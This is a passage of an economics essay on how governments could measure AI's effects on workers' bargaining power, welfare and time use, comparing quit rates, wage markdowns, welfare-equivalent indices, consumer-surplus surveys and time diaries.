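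Job-to-job moves are a better proxy because they exclude people who quit to study or care for a relative. Azar and colleagues counted a move when someone started a new job within 90 days of leaving the old one. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points in highly exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, which is 29 percent of its average before ChatGPT. The national quit rate can stay fairly steady despite a drop that large in one part of the workforce. Their data come from online professional profiles, and the delay is short, since the paper is dated August and includes data up to June 2026. But the data exclude people without such profiles and belong to a private company.

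### The lowest wage people would accept

Statisticians can also ask workers about their alternatives, as the New York Fed does every four months in its *SCE Labor Market Survey*. According to Liberty Street Economics, respondents imagine being offered a job today in a line of work they would consider, and give the lowest pay they would accept, which economists call the reservation wage. This is close to the second term of the formula, so it should fall when AI makes other jobs scarcer.

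The reservation wage is hard to interpret in practice. It averaged a record $84,762 in March 2026, which could reflect workers' confidence, or respondents may have wanted more money because leaving a secure job felt risky. In the same survey, they put their chance of moving to a new employer at 9.7 percent, the lowest in five years, and their satisfaction with pay was the lowest since the series began in 2014. Prices had also risen, and the $84,762 figure isn't adjusted for inflation.

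The series is also volatile. PYMNTS's *Workers Open to Lower Wage Amid Perceived Decline in Labor Market* reported that it dropped from $82,135 to $74,236 between two surveys in spring 2025. It then rose by 14 percent within a year. Pay doesn't move that sharply, so much of the change was probably noise, and a 5 percent fall caused by AI would be impossible to pick out.

A simpler and better question, which the New York Fed also includes in its monthly consumer survey, is how likely people think they would be to find a new job if they lost their current one. The reported likelihood fell to a record low in December 2025, according to the bank's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (8 January 2026). Workers who underestimate their chances will still bargain less hard.

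### Unions and strikes

About a tenth of American employees belong to a union, according to figures the government collects through its household survey and publishes once a year. Union coverage, which also includes non-members whose pay a union negotiates, is slightly higher. These figures are reliable and cheap to collect, but they change too slowly to serve as a warning. Coverage has dropped unusually fast in Germany, but even there, Byambasuren reports, the share of employment under industry-wide agreements took eleven years to fall from 59 to 48 percent.

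Coverage can also stay the same while agreements bind employers less. German employers increasingly use "opening clauses" to depart from the industry agreement, but their workers still count as covered.

Strikes are more visible, and the American government lists large ones every month. But a year with no strikes could mean either that unions are strong enough to win without striking or that they are too weak to try. And if AI software can keep processing insurance claims while the clerks are on the picket line, their strike loses most of its force, even though union membership and the number of strikes haven't changed.

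### Estimating the wage markdown

The most direct measure of employers' power is the wage markdown, the gap between what an additional worker adds to revenue and what that worker earns. The gap exists because employers can't hire as many workers as they want at the going wage.

Take a firm with 10 workers at $20 an hour. To attract an eleventh it must offer $21, and it has to pay everyone the same. The eleventh worker then costs $31, their own $21 plus an extra $1 for each of the others. The firm won't hire anyone who adds less than $31, so it pays $21 for work worth about half as much again. In general,

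worker's marginal product ÷ wage = 1 + 1/ε

where ε is the percentage by which the firm's workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. If workers would all leave over a small pay cut, ε is enormous and the ratio is 1. If they have few alternatives, ε is small and the ratio is large.

Statisticians can estimate a worker's marginal product from plants' accounts, though they can't observe it directly. *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market* (Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh, 2019), a draft of the best-known American study, sets out the method. The researchers use records of many plants to estimate how much output rises when a plant uses 1 percent more of a given input. They then divide that number by the input's cost as a share of the plant's revenue. For materials, which a plant can buy freely at the market price, the result reflects only the plant's markup, or how far it can price its products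 above cost. For labour, the result combines that markup with the plant's power over its workers. Dividing the labour result by the materials result removes the markup and leaves the markdown.

For example, suppose 1 percent more materials raises output by 0.6 percent and materials cost 50 percent of revenue. The markup is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.36 percent and wages are 20 percent of revenue, the same ratio for labour is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8. The markdown is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5, so workers receive 67 cents of each additional dollar they generate.

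The published version of *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) reports an average markdown of 1.53 for American manufacturing plants, which means workers earn 65 cents of each additional dollar they generate. The sector-wide markdown fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has risen sharply since. Markdowns vary widely among plants in the same industry, and the draft shows that they tend to be larger at larger plants. It also shows that the concentration of local employment is a poor proxy for markdowns, because concentration also fell but didn't start rising in the early 2000s as the markdown did.

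The method has serious limits as a warning system. The plant records end in 2014, eight years before publication, and cover only manufacturing, which has few of the jobs most exposed to AI. Researchers also need access to confidential files. If a big plant can force down its suppliers' prices, the materials ratio no longer isolates the markup, and the estimated markdown will be wrong.

Byambasuren applied the same approach to German manufacturing and found that workers at the average plant receive 79 cents of the marginal euro they generate. The markdown has shrunk since 1997, so workers appear to have gained bargaining power while union coverage was collapsing. A government tracking only one of these measures could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from a government tracking only the other.

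A quicker method measures how much departures respond to pay. When they respond less, employers have more room to cut pay. Azar and colleagues estimate that in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, 1 percent higher pay reduced departures by 5.2 percent before ChatGPT and 2.9 percent after. Under a standard rule, these estimates imply that workers' marginal product was 10 percent above their pay before ChatGPT and 17 percent above it after, a calculation they call illustrative. The gap between marginal product and pay also widened by 38 percent in the least exposed fifth, so something other than AI, such as the cooling of the job market after 2022, may account for part of the change.

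### Weaker workers or more dominant firms?

Worker power might also explain why the American labour share has fallen since 2000. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) start from an economy in which some firms earn more than they need to stay in business. Workers with a strong union can claim part of that surplus. If the union disappears, profits rise and the labour share falls, even though the firm has no more power over its customers than before.

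The main rival explanation is that firms have become more dominant. According to a summary by Hershbein and colleagues, David Autor and other economists found that the largest "superstar" firms in each industry had taken a much bigger share of sales, and that this was enough to explain the decline in the labour share. These firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on pay, so the national labour share falls as they grow.

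Weaker bargaining power for workers and greater power for firms to raise prices would both increase profits and lower the labour share. Stansbury and Summers use unemployment to choose between these explanations. The lowest unemployment rate that America can sustain without rising inflation has fallen. Greater power to raise prices would not explain this, but weaker bargaining power would, because workers with little power don't win large raises even when jobs are plentiful. Stansbury and Summers also find that measures of reduced worker power are associated with lower wages and higher profit shares across individuals, industries and states.

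The unemployment argument is persuasive, but most of the fall in the labour share came after 2000, when the decline in union membership had slowed. Membership fell from about 20 percent of employees in 1983 to 13 percent in 2000, and by only about 3 points since. The manufacturing markdown fits the timing of the labour share's fall better.

*Monopoly Myths* (2020), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that almost none of labour's lost share of national income became profit, and that most of it went to rent, including the rent that the accounts assume homeowners pay themselves. If so, both explanations are doubtful, since both predict higher profits. But the business-sector labour share, which excludes homeowners' assumed rent, has also fallen steeply.

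A government can start measuring workers' bargaining power before it settles this dispute, but it has to settle the dispute before it chooses a remedy, because breaking up dominant firms would do little for workers whose real problem is the loss of their union.

### Which measures could be official now

| Measure | Frequency and delay | Extra cost | Official monthly or quarterly series? |
|---|---|---|---|
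| Quit rate | Monthly, one month | None | Already exists |
| Job-to-job moves | Monthly, about one month | Small, from the existing household survey | Yes |
| Chance of finding another job | Monthly, about a week | One more question in a large survey | Yes |
| Reservation wage | Every four months | A much larger sample | Not yet |
| Union coverage | Yearly | None | No, too slow to need it |
| Large strikes | Monthly | None | Already exists, but hard to interpret |
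| Markdown from plant records | Years | Confidential data and specialist staff | No |
| Markdown from departures | A few months | Private data | Experimental only |

Job-to-job moves are the most useful addition. Interviewers for the American household survey already ask people whether they still work for the same employer as last month and what their occupation is, so statisticians could publish separate rates for occupations with high and low AI exposure. They would probably have to do this quarterly, since one month's sample would be too small. Both rates would fall in a recession, but if only the exposed group's rate fell while unemployment stayed low, the government would have reason to look at starting pay in those jobs before the annual wage figures arrived.

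## The case for welfare-equivalent measures

Starting pay in AI-exposed jobs could fall in a year when medicines improve, software gets cheaper and people work fewer hours. With separate indicators, a government has to judge whether people have gained or lost overall. A welfare-equivalent measure combines the changes into one figure, the change in consumption or income that would leave people as much better or worse off as all the changes together.

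The main argument for a single figure is that people who read a page of indicators weigh them anyway, usually without stating the weights. Publishing a formula lets others criticize the weights. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) derives its weights from the economics of how people trade one good thing for another. This is a better basis than that of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which puts income, life expectancy and education on scales from zero to one and averages them. The index's method doesn't show how much income a year of life is worth.

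### Consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality

Imagine someone about to live a whole life as a random person in a particular country and year. They don't know whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or how long they will live. Jones and Klenow ask by what factor, λ, they would have to multiply consumption in a base year to make this person indifferent between the base year and another year. If λ is 0.9, life in the other year is as good as life in the base year with 10 percent less consumption. In its simplest version, the formula is:

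log λ = u × (e − e₀)/e₀ + (log c − log c₀) + (v − v₀) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

The subscript 0 marks the base year.

- **Life expectancy** is e, and u is the value of a year of life to the average person. Jones and Klenow set it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with other studies. In their comparison of France with the United States, an extra year of life expectancy counts as much as almost 6 percent more consumption.
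- **Consumption** is c, the average per person, including what governments provide. The logarithm makes a 10 percent gain count equally for a rich person and a poor one.
- **Leisure** enters through v, which falls with the square of the share of waking hours that people spend working. The sixtieth hour in a week therefore costs a worker more than the twentieth.
- **Inequality** is σ, the standard deviation of log consumption. It lowers welfare because someone with an even chance of consuming 50 or 150 would accept a certain 87 instead, although the average is 100.

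To get annual growth over T years, divide log λ by T.

Suppose that in one year average consumption rises by 3 percent and σ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while hours and life expectancy stay the same. Then:

log λ = log 1.03 − ½(0.7² − 0.6²) = 0.030 − 0.065 = −0.035

Welfare falls by about 3.5 percent in a year when consumption, and probably GDP, grows well. The rise in inequality that causes this fall would be extraordinary for one year. In the American survey that Jones and Klenow use, inequality (σ) rose only from 0.508 to 0.539 between 1984 and 2006. But a smaller rise, from 0.6 to 0.65, would cancel 3 percent growth.

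This version assumes that consumption follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For their main results, Jones and Klenow drop that assumption and use data on each person's consumption and hours worked from large household surveys.

### Close to GDP across countries

Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, this measure and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, mainly because the richest country in the sample has more than 64 times the income of the poorest. With incomes that far apart, gaps of 25 or 50 percent between welfare and income barely affect the correlation. France, for example, had 67 percent of American GDP per person in 2005 but 92 percent of American welfare, because French people lived 2.7 years longer, worked far less and consumed more equally.

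For a government watching one country, growth rates matter more than levels. Jones and Klenow's figures for the United States between 1984 and 2006 are:

| | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 2.11 |
| Longer lives | +0.89 |
| Larger share of output consumed | +0.51 |
| Less leisure | −0.10 |
| More unequal consumption | −0.24 |
| More unequal leisure | −0.08 |
| **Growth in welfare** | **3.09** |

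The consumption term would be useful during an AI boom. If GDP grew only because companies were building data centres, consumption would stay flat and so would this part of the index. (The investment might pay off in later consumption, which the index would count when it arrived.)

In the United States, welfare on this measure grew a full percentage point faster than GDP, even though Piketty and colleagues found almost no growth in the average pre-tax income of the poorer half of adults over roughly the same decades. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns income before tax and the other counts consumption and longer lives. But a government that relied on the welfare figure would have seen no cause for concern. The measure's adjustment for inequality may also be too small. Jones and Klenow acknowledge that their survey shows only a modest rise in consumption inequality, and that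 other researchers think it rose as much as income inequality.

### How a layoff can count as a gain

The leisure term in Jones and Klenow's formula is a serious problem for detecting harm from AI, because the formula treats all time outside paid work as leisure or housework and has no separate term for losing a job that someone wanted to keep.

With their settings, v equals −7.1 times the square of the share of waking hours worked. Someone working 2,000 of their 5,840 waking hours a year has a v of −0.83, and someone with no job has a v of 0. Losing the job therefore adds 0.83 to log welfare, which outweighs any cut in consumption of up to 56 percent. If a tenth of the population lost full-time jobs and half their consumption, and nothing else changed, the index would rise by 1.4 percent.

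Jones and Klenow chose these settings by assuming that the average American worker had picked the hours that suited them. That assumption is reasonable for comparing French and American holidays, but not for measuring the effects of a wave of layoffs. A statistical office could fix this by giving no credit for free time to people who want work and can't find it. The fix would cost little because household surveys already identify the unemployed. The measure would still count unemployment only as lost income, ignoring any loss of purpose or status.

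### The value of life and the weight on inequality

Jones and Klenow value a life at $6 million, but they also test $5 million and $7 million, neither of which is unreasonable. Suppose that, in the earlier example, new medicines also raise life expectancy by 0.6 years. At $6 million, this gain almost exactly cancels the 3.5 percent loss. At $5 million, welfare falls by about 0.7 percent, and at $7 million it rises by about 0.5 percent. A minister could therefore report progress or decline from the same data by choosing a different value.

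The weight on inequality matters even more. In a more general formula, the inequality term is ½γσ², where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Jones and Klenow use a γ of 1, which makes a dollar worth twice as much to someone with half the consumption. With a γ of 2, it is worth four times as much.

| γ | Change in welfare when consumption rises 3% and σ goes from 0.6 to 0.7 |
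|---|---|
| 0 (inequality doesn't matter) | +3.0% |
| 0.4 | +0.4% |
| 1 | −3.5% |
| 2 | −9.6% |

People's choices about risk give some evidence on γ, but how much weight a government should put on its poorest citizens is a moral question. A statistical office could at best publish the result for several values of γ. If the sign is the same for all of them, the choice of γ doesn't matter much.

Even with an agreed γ, the total can rise while some people lose. If half the population loses 10 percent of its consumption and the other half gains 20 percent, welfare at a γ of 1 rises by 3.9 percent. Longer lives can also offset lower consumption in the total, and those who live longer may not be those who lost their jobs. Since the formula is a sum, a statistical office can easily publish each term beside the total, but the terms still wouldn't show who had lost.

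### Using people's own trade-offs

Jones and Klenow apply one set of preferences to everybody, and they list this among the main limits of their work. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and others prefer a measure called equivalent income, which uses each person's own preferences. It is the income that would leave someone exactly as well off as they are now if the rest of their life were at a chosen reference level, such as full health:

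equivalent income = actual income − what the person would give up to reach the reference level

Two people might each have an income of $50,000 and the same chronic illness. If one would give up $20,000 for full health and the other $5,000, their equivalent incomes are $30,000 and $45,000.

Equivalent income would handle layoffs much better. Suppose two programmers each earned $80,000 a year before AI replaced them, and now receive the same amount from the government. One would give up $15,000 a year to have the job back, and the other is glad to be rid of it. With the old job as the reference, the first has an equivalent income of $65,000 and the second at least $80,000. Household disposable income would be the same for both, and Jones and Klenow's formula would show a gain for both.

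The choice of reference affects how large each person's loss looks and how people compare with one another, but not whether a particular person has gained or lost, because equivalent income rises only when that person prefers the new situation. A count of people who have lost would therefore be more reliable than a national total, which also depends on how much weight inequality is given.

Finding out what people would give up is difficult. Few respondents have had to put a price on their health or their job, and small changes in wording can change their answers a lot. Researchers can instead estimate preferences for broad groups, but this loses much of the individual detail that makes the measure attractive. Jones and Klenow cite an earlier calculation by Fleurbaey and Guillaume Gaulier that adjusted the incomes of 24 rich countries for life expectancy, leisure and inequality.

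### Rescaling GDP by the Gini coefficient

A much simpler approach is to multiply GDP per person by a measure of equality. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes this index as a warning signal that any government could calculate each year from published data:

index = (1 − G) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer prices

G is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. Kandasamy then divides each year's result by the 2010 result. In all seven G7 countries, the index has grown more slowly than GDP per person, and the gap has widened since 2022.

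Most of that gap probably comes from a mistake in the formula. Real GDP already excludes inflation, so dividing it by consumer prices removes inflation twice. Kandasamy defends the step by noting that GDP and household budgets cover different goods, but dividing GDP at current prices by consumer prices once would account for that. The paper mentions this version as a check for future work.

If output and inequality never changed and all prices rose by 2 percent a year, the index would fall every year. By the ninth year it would be below 0.85, Kandasamy's illustrative danger level, though nobody would be any worse off. The American Gini coefficient has risen only from 0.400 to 0.418 since 2010, which lowers the index by 3 percent. Consumer prices have risen 24.6 percent since January 2019, by Kandasamy's figures, which lowers the index by 20 percent.

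A corrected index would still be crude but usable. In the example where σ goes from 0.6 to 0.7, the Gini coefficient rises from about 0.33 to 0.38, and the corrected index falls by 4.8 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for Jones and Klenow's formula. Multiplying by 1 − G is a judgement about how much inequality matters, which users can't adjust, although Kandasamy presents the index as free of modelling assumptions. The index also leaves out leisure and health.

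A companion paper, Kandasamy's *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), gives a good reason not to make any single figure a target. It multiplies scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability into one index, then has simulated decision-makers learn by trial and error how to raise it. The decision-makers settled on heavy automation with little redistribution, which scored well but defeated the purpose of the index. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum.

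### Adding consumer surplus to GDP

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, adds an estimate of consumer surplus to GDP. The surplus that GDP leaves out is large for AI. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, calculate that only a few percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for it in the spring of 2025. They list three ways to value the free use: the cost of providing it, the price of the paid version, or the value people place on it in surveys and choice experiments.

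GDP-B uses choice experiments. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed them as a cheap supplement to the national accounts. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

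share who accept = Λ(α + β log p)

Here p is the payment, Λ is an S-shaped function that keeps the share between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The median valuation is the payment that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the refusal curve, up to $500. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 gives the yearly total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
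| People surveyed | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Mean valuation per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27. A third survey, of 2,000 people, put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* Most of the growth up to March came from higher valuations. Between March and July, the average valuation fell slightly, but the total rose because more people were using AI.

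The gap between mean and median shows how unevenly people benefit. Half of users in March would have given up every chatbot for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. If every user valued chatbots at the median, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right figure for a national total, but it depends heavily on the $500 cap. If the people who refused $500 would have required $1,000, the mean would rise by $60 and the total to about $255 billion.

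Respondents in these surveys did not have to give anything up, so they had little reason to think hard about their answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could bias the level of the estimates, but argue that the bias should be similar in each survey, which would make changes between surveys more reliable than the levels. They also use an online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than most people.

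The $183 billion in consumer surplus is about 0.6 percent of American GDP. It rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of GDP, so including it would raise measured growth only a little so far. Including it could also hide a large loss. If a million workers each lost $60,000 in pay to their employers' profits, GDP would stay the same, since the $60 billion would only have moved from wages to profits. GDP-B would still have risen because it counts the $67 billion gain in consumer surplus.

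### Products people wish did not exist

A high valuation doesn't prove that a product has made its users better off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. The students stated the payment they would need, and the researchers later drew real cash offers at random and applied them according to those answers. The table shows users' average answers for four weeks without the platform.

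| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| The student leaves, and others get the same request | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participating students on campus leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

GDP-B asks the kind of question in the first row and would record a benefit of $55 for TikTok. The last row is closer to a world without the product, and there the benefit turns into a loss. Bursztyn and colleagues explain the difference with a simple identity:

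value of access = value of the product's existence − wellbeing of someone left out

On these averages, using TikTok when other students do is $24 worse for a student than a campus without it, and being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse. Keeping the app is therefore worth $55 to each student. Students make a sensible choice by staying to avoid the larger loss, yet many end up worse off than if nobody used the app. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

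The result doesn't come from a general dislike of technology. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of respondents would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57 percent for TikTok and 58 percent for Instagram. The size of the effect is uncertain, because only 33 percent of TikTok's own users would prefer a world without it, well below the 60 percent who were willing to pay for a campus-wide exit. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the experiment, and older users may feel differently.

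Chatbots are less social than Instagram, but they could create a similar trap at work. Nearly half of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for their jobs. An employee whose colleagues all use AI may need a large payment to stop using it, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind. The same employee might still prefer that nobody in the office had it.

The GDP-B question also leaves out the fear of losing one's job to AI. In the same survey, 20 percent of users thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. Giving up ChatGPT for a month wouldn't protect that job, so a worker who expects AI to ruin them could still rationally demand $500 to do it. A statistical office could test for both problems by also asking how much people would pay, or need to be paid, for their whole occupation to stop using AI. The answers would be hypothetical,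 but they would at least compare life with AI to life without it.

### Could a statistical office publish one each year?

The simple version of Jones and Klenow's measure needs only average consumption, hours worked, life expectancy and a measure of inequality. They calculated it for 152 countries from public data, filling some gaps with American values. Most rich countries could produce it every year with a small team. On average, it differs by 6.7 percent from the version that uses detailed surveys, largely because it leaves out inequality in working hours. If that error stayed constant, it would cancel out of the growth rate. But if AI left some people without work while others kept long hours, the error would change and distort the growth rate when people most needed it to be accurate.

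The detailed version needs surveys of both spending and hours worked. Britain has surveyed household spending every year since 1957, but Jones and Klenow's *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016) notes that the French survey runs every five years and the Chinese one every seven. In 2006, the American survey captured only 62 percent of the consumption in the national accounts.

Consumption figures arrive quickly, so the timing of a welfare-equivalent measure would depend on the inequality data. If those data took as long as the survey behind BEA's distributional accounts, the measure would come out about a year late. A statistical office could publish sooner by reusing the previous year's inequality data, but the early estimate would miss any new divergence between rich and poor.

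GDP-B surveys are much faster. The typical respondent in the AI study finished in just over three minutes, and the researchers published the March 2026 results in mid-April. A statistical office could repeat the survey every quarter at modest cost. Covering everything people consume would be far harder, because goods substitute for one another. If people switch from search engines to chatbots, a survey of chatbots alone captures the gain but misses the falling value of search. For now, GDP-B is more practical as a supplement covering a few free or fast-changing products than as a complete account of welfare.

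Equivalent income would take the most work to develop, because the office would have to design and test questions about trade-offs before anyone could trust a trend. The office could sensibly start by adding a few questions to an existing household survey, asking people who had recently lost a job how much income they would give up to get it back.

The value of life is a smaller obstacle than the measure's treatment of time, because governments already use such values when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. For each year, Jones and Klenow assume that people will face that year's death rates and working hours for the rest of their lives, while their consumption grows by 2 percent a year. They warn that the measure is "not good at capturing transition dynamics". If AI were about to eliminate the jobs of workers still on full pay, the formula would project decades of rising consumption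 for them, and the index would fall only after their spending fell.

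## The case for time-use data

Jones and Klenow's formula can count a layoff as a gain in leisure. A time diary gives much more detail about how people spend their time, because respondents record everything they did over one day, with start and stop times. Everyone has 24 hours in a day, so an hour no longer spent on one activity must be spent on another.

Suppose AI saves an accountant two hours a day. She might go home early on full pay, or spend the time looking after her father. Her employer might give her so many new clients that she works longer than before, or might cut her hours and her pay. If the firm's sales don't change, GDP is the same whether she has gained free time, taken on unpaid care or lost work. A time-use diary would show the longer day and the unpaid care, but it would be harder to distinguish free time from lost work.

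The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives the average day of Americans aged 15 and over in 2025:

| Activity | Hours a day (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Sleep and personal care | 9.8 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.2 |
| Paid work, job search and related travel | 3.3 |
| Housework, cooking and repairs | 2.0 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.2 |
| Shopping and using services | 0.7 |
| Caring for other people | 0.6 |
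| Education | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Paid work looks low because the average includes weekends, students and retired people. Full-time workers put in 8.1 hours on the days they worked.

### How a diary survey works

BLS pays the Census Bureau to run the survey. Each month the Census Bureau selects about 2,050 households that have just finished their last interview for the monthly household survey, picks one person aged 15 or over from each, and assigns that person a day of the week to report on. Half the sample reports on a weekday and half on a weekend day, since weekends would otherwise have too few diaries.

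An interviewer phones the day after the assigned day and asks what the person did from 4 a.m. that day to 4 a.m. the next, for how long, where and with whom. If nobody answers, the interviewer tries again on the same weekday for up to eight weeks. The interview takes about 20 minutes. Someone other than the interviewer then gives each activity a six-digit code, a second person codes the diary again, and an adjudicator settles any differences, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026).

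Statisticians calculate the average for each activity as

average hours = Σ(weight × hours) ÷ Σ(weight)

where people who didn't do the activity count as zero. The weights restore weekdays to five-sevenths of the total and correct for groups that are less likely to respond.

The coding rules can make harm from AI harder to see. Job search falls under "working and work-related activities", so a day that a laid-off programmer spends on applications counts in the same broad category as a day at a job. Apart from childcare, interviewers record only the main activity, so an employee who chats with colleagues while software drafts a report will probably just say "working".

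### Counting unpleasant time

A diary of hours doesn't show how people felt during them. In *National Time Accounting* (2009), the economist Alan Krueger, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues proposed collecting both. Their interviewers picked three moments from each person's diary at random and asked how happy, stressed, sad or in pain the person had felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. A stretch of time counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling was a negative one. The U-index is the share of time that people spend this way:

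U-index = unpleasant hours ÷ all waking hours

This rule doesn't require people to use the scale in the same way. If one person gives every feeling a higher number than another person would, the order of that person's feelings is still the same. But the rule counts mild irritation and severe pain equally.

Suppose AI takes over the paperwork of an office worker who is awake for 16 hours a day. Before the change, she spent 2 hours on paperwork and 1 hour commuting, both of which she found stressful, and 6 hours on the rest of her job, which she enjoyed. She also spent 2 hours on housework and 5 on leisure, neither of them unpleasant.

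| | Paid work | Leisure | Unpleasant time | U-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 hours | 5 hours | 3 hours | 19% |
| She goes home early | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6% |
| She spends 2 stressful hours checking AI's work | 8 | 5 | 3 | 19% |
| She loses her job | 0 | 11 | 7 | 44% |

In the last row she has 11 hours of leisure, the most of the four cases. Her day is still the worst, because she is miserable for 4 of those hours and spends another 3 unhappily applying for jobs.

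Asking about feelings every year costs money. A cheaper shortcut is to measure once how unpleasant each activity is and apply those rates to later diaries. Krueger used this shortcut to compare American time use since the 1960s, but it would fail for the worker who lost her job. Because her leisure was pleasant before the layoff, the shortcut would treat all 11 hours as pleasant and leave her U-index unchanged at 19 percent.

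Even a properly measured U-index may miss much of the harm of unemployment. Knabe and colleagues interviewed employed and unemployed Germans for *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010). The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives and felt worse than employed people during similar activities. But their average mood over the day was about the same, because they didn't have to spend it at work, which most people enjoy less than leisure. A government that cares about status and purpose would need to ask about them separately.

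### Longer days, slacker days or more time online?

Three recent studies of AI and time use seem to contradict one another. Only *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) is based on full diaries. It compares occupations by AI exposure, using American diaries from 2004 to 2023 that cover about 124,000 people of working age outside the technology sector. Between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours and leisure fell by 3.85 hours in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure, relative to one at the 25th.

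That effect is suspiciously large. It is about a tenth of the average working week, in a year when many exposed workers had barely tried the technology. If the share of workers using ChatGPT were 33 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, and those additional users accounted for the whole effect, each of them would have had to work over 11 extra hours a week. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, so part of the rise might be explained by something else that lengthened office hours in 2023, such as orders to return to the workplace.

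Over the full two decades, Jiang and colleagues find a smaller difference of 2.25 hours a week, or 1.15 when they compare each occupation only with itself over time. For this estimate, they measured exposure by having a language model compare job descriptions with about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents. Those patents include Microsoft's auto-completion and Apple's multi-touch gestures, so the result is partly about computers in general. Most of the lost leisure was time spent relaxing, socialising or travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

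They argue that hours rose because AI makes an hour of work more valuable and easier to monitor, and because workers with little bargaining power can't take the gain as time off. They find that hours rose most where a few employers dominate local hiring, which supports this explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard, however, found no change in hours in Danish employment records.

South Korean workers reported the opposite in an online survey of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025, described in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026). Suh and Oh asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much workers produced. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported 3.8 percent less working time, a saving of 1.4 percent when averaged over all workers. People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers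 mostly took the gain as leisure on the job.

This is plausible for salaried staff with a fixed amount to do, and users who saved more time were also more satisfied with their work. But the evidence for on-the-job leisure is weaker than the headline claim suggests. Suh and Oh report that leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. If users stayed at work just as long, a 3.8 percent cut in active work should have raised that share by about 3 points. The 1.3 figure would fit if it referred to all workers rather than users. Respondents also had to guess how long tasks would have taken without AI. If they guessed poorly, the correlation between reported time savings and output would be close to zero even if some of the saved time went into producing more.

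The third study, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), tracked web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, the researchers compared households by their predicted adoption rather than their actual adoption. They based the prediction on how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites that a chatbot could partly replace.

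They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold and did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as job search and education. They infer that ChatGPT roughly doubled the efficiency of those tasks and that households spent the time saved on entertainment.

Households with exposure one standard deviation above average were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT than households with average exposure. The method divides the difference in leisure browsing between these two groups by 0.025, so a gap of less than 4 percent is enough to produce the 4.5-fold effect. If a quarter of that gap had some other cause, the estimate would drop to about threefold. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline, so some of the extra leisure browsing may have replaced time on a phone or watching television.

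All three findings could be true at once. People could stay at work longer, work less intensely, and finish online errands faster at home. Jiang and colleagues cover the whole day but don't know who used AI. Suh and Oh can detect slack inside working hours, which diaries mostly miss, but rely on users' own estimates. Blank and colleagues observe behaviour directly, but only a small part of it. None of the three studies shows that AI has changed the total amount of leisure in a country.

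### A shrinking survey

The American survey is one of the few time-use surveys that run all year, every year, but it is getting smaller. Its response rate averaged 45.1 percent in 2016–18 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *ATUS 1220-0175 Supporting Statement B*) and 35.7 percent in 2021–23 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*). In 2025 it reached about 6,100 people, a response rate of about 26 percent if the number of eligible households was the same as in 2021–23.

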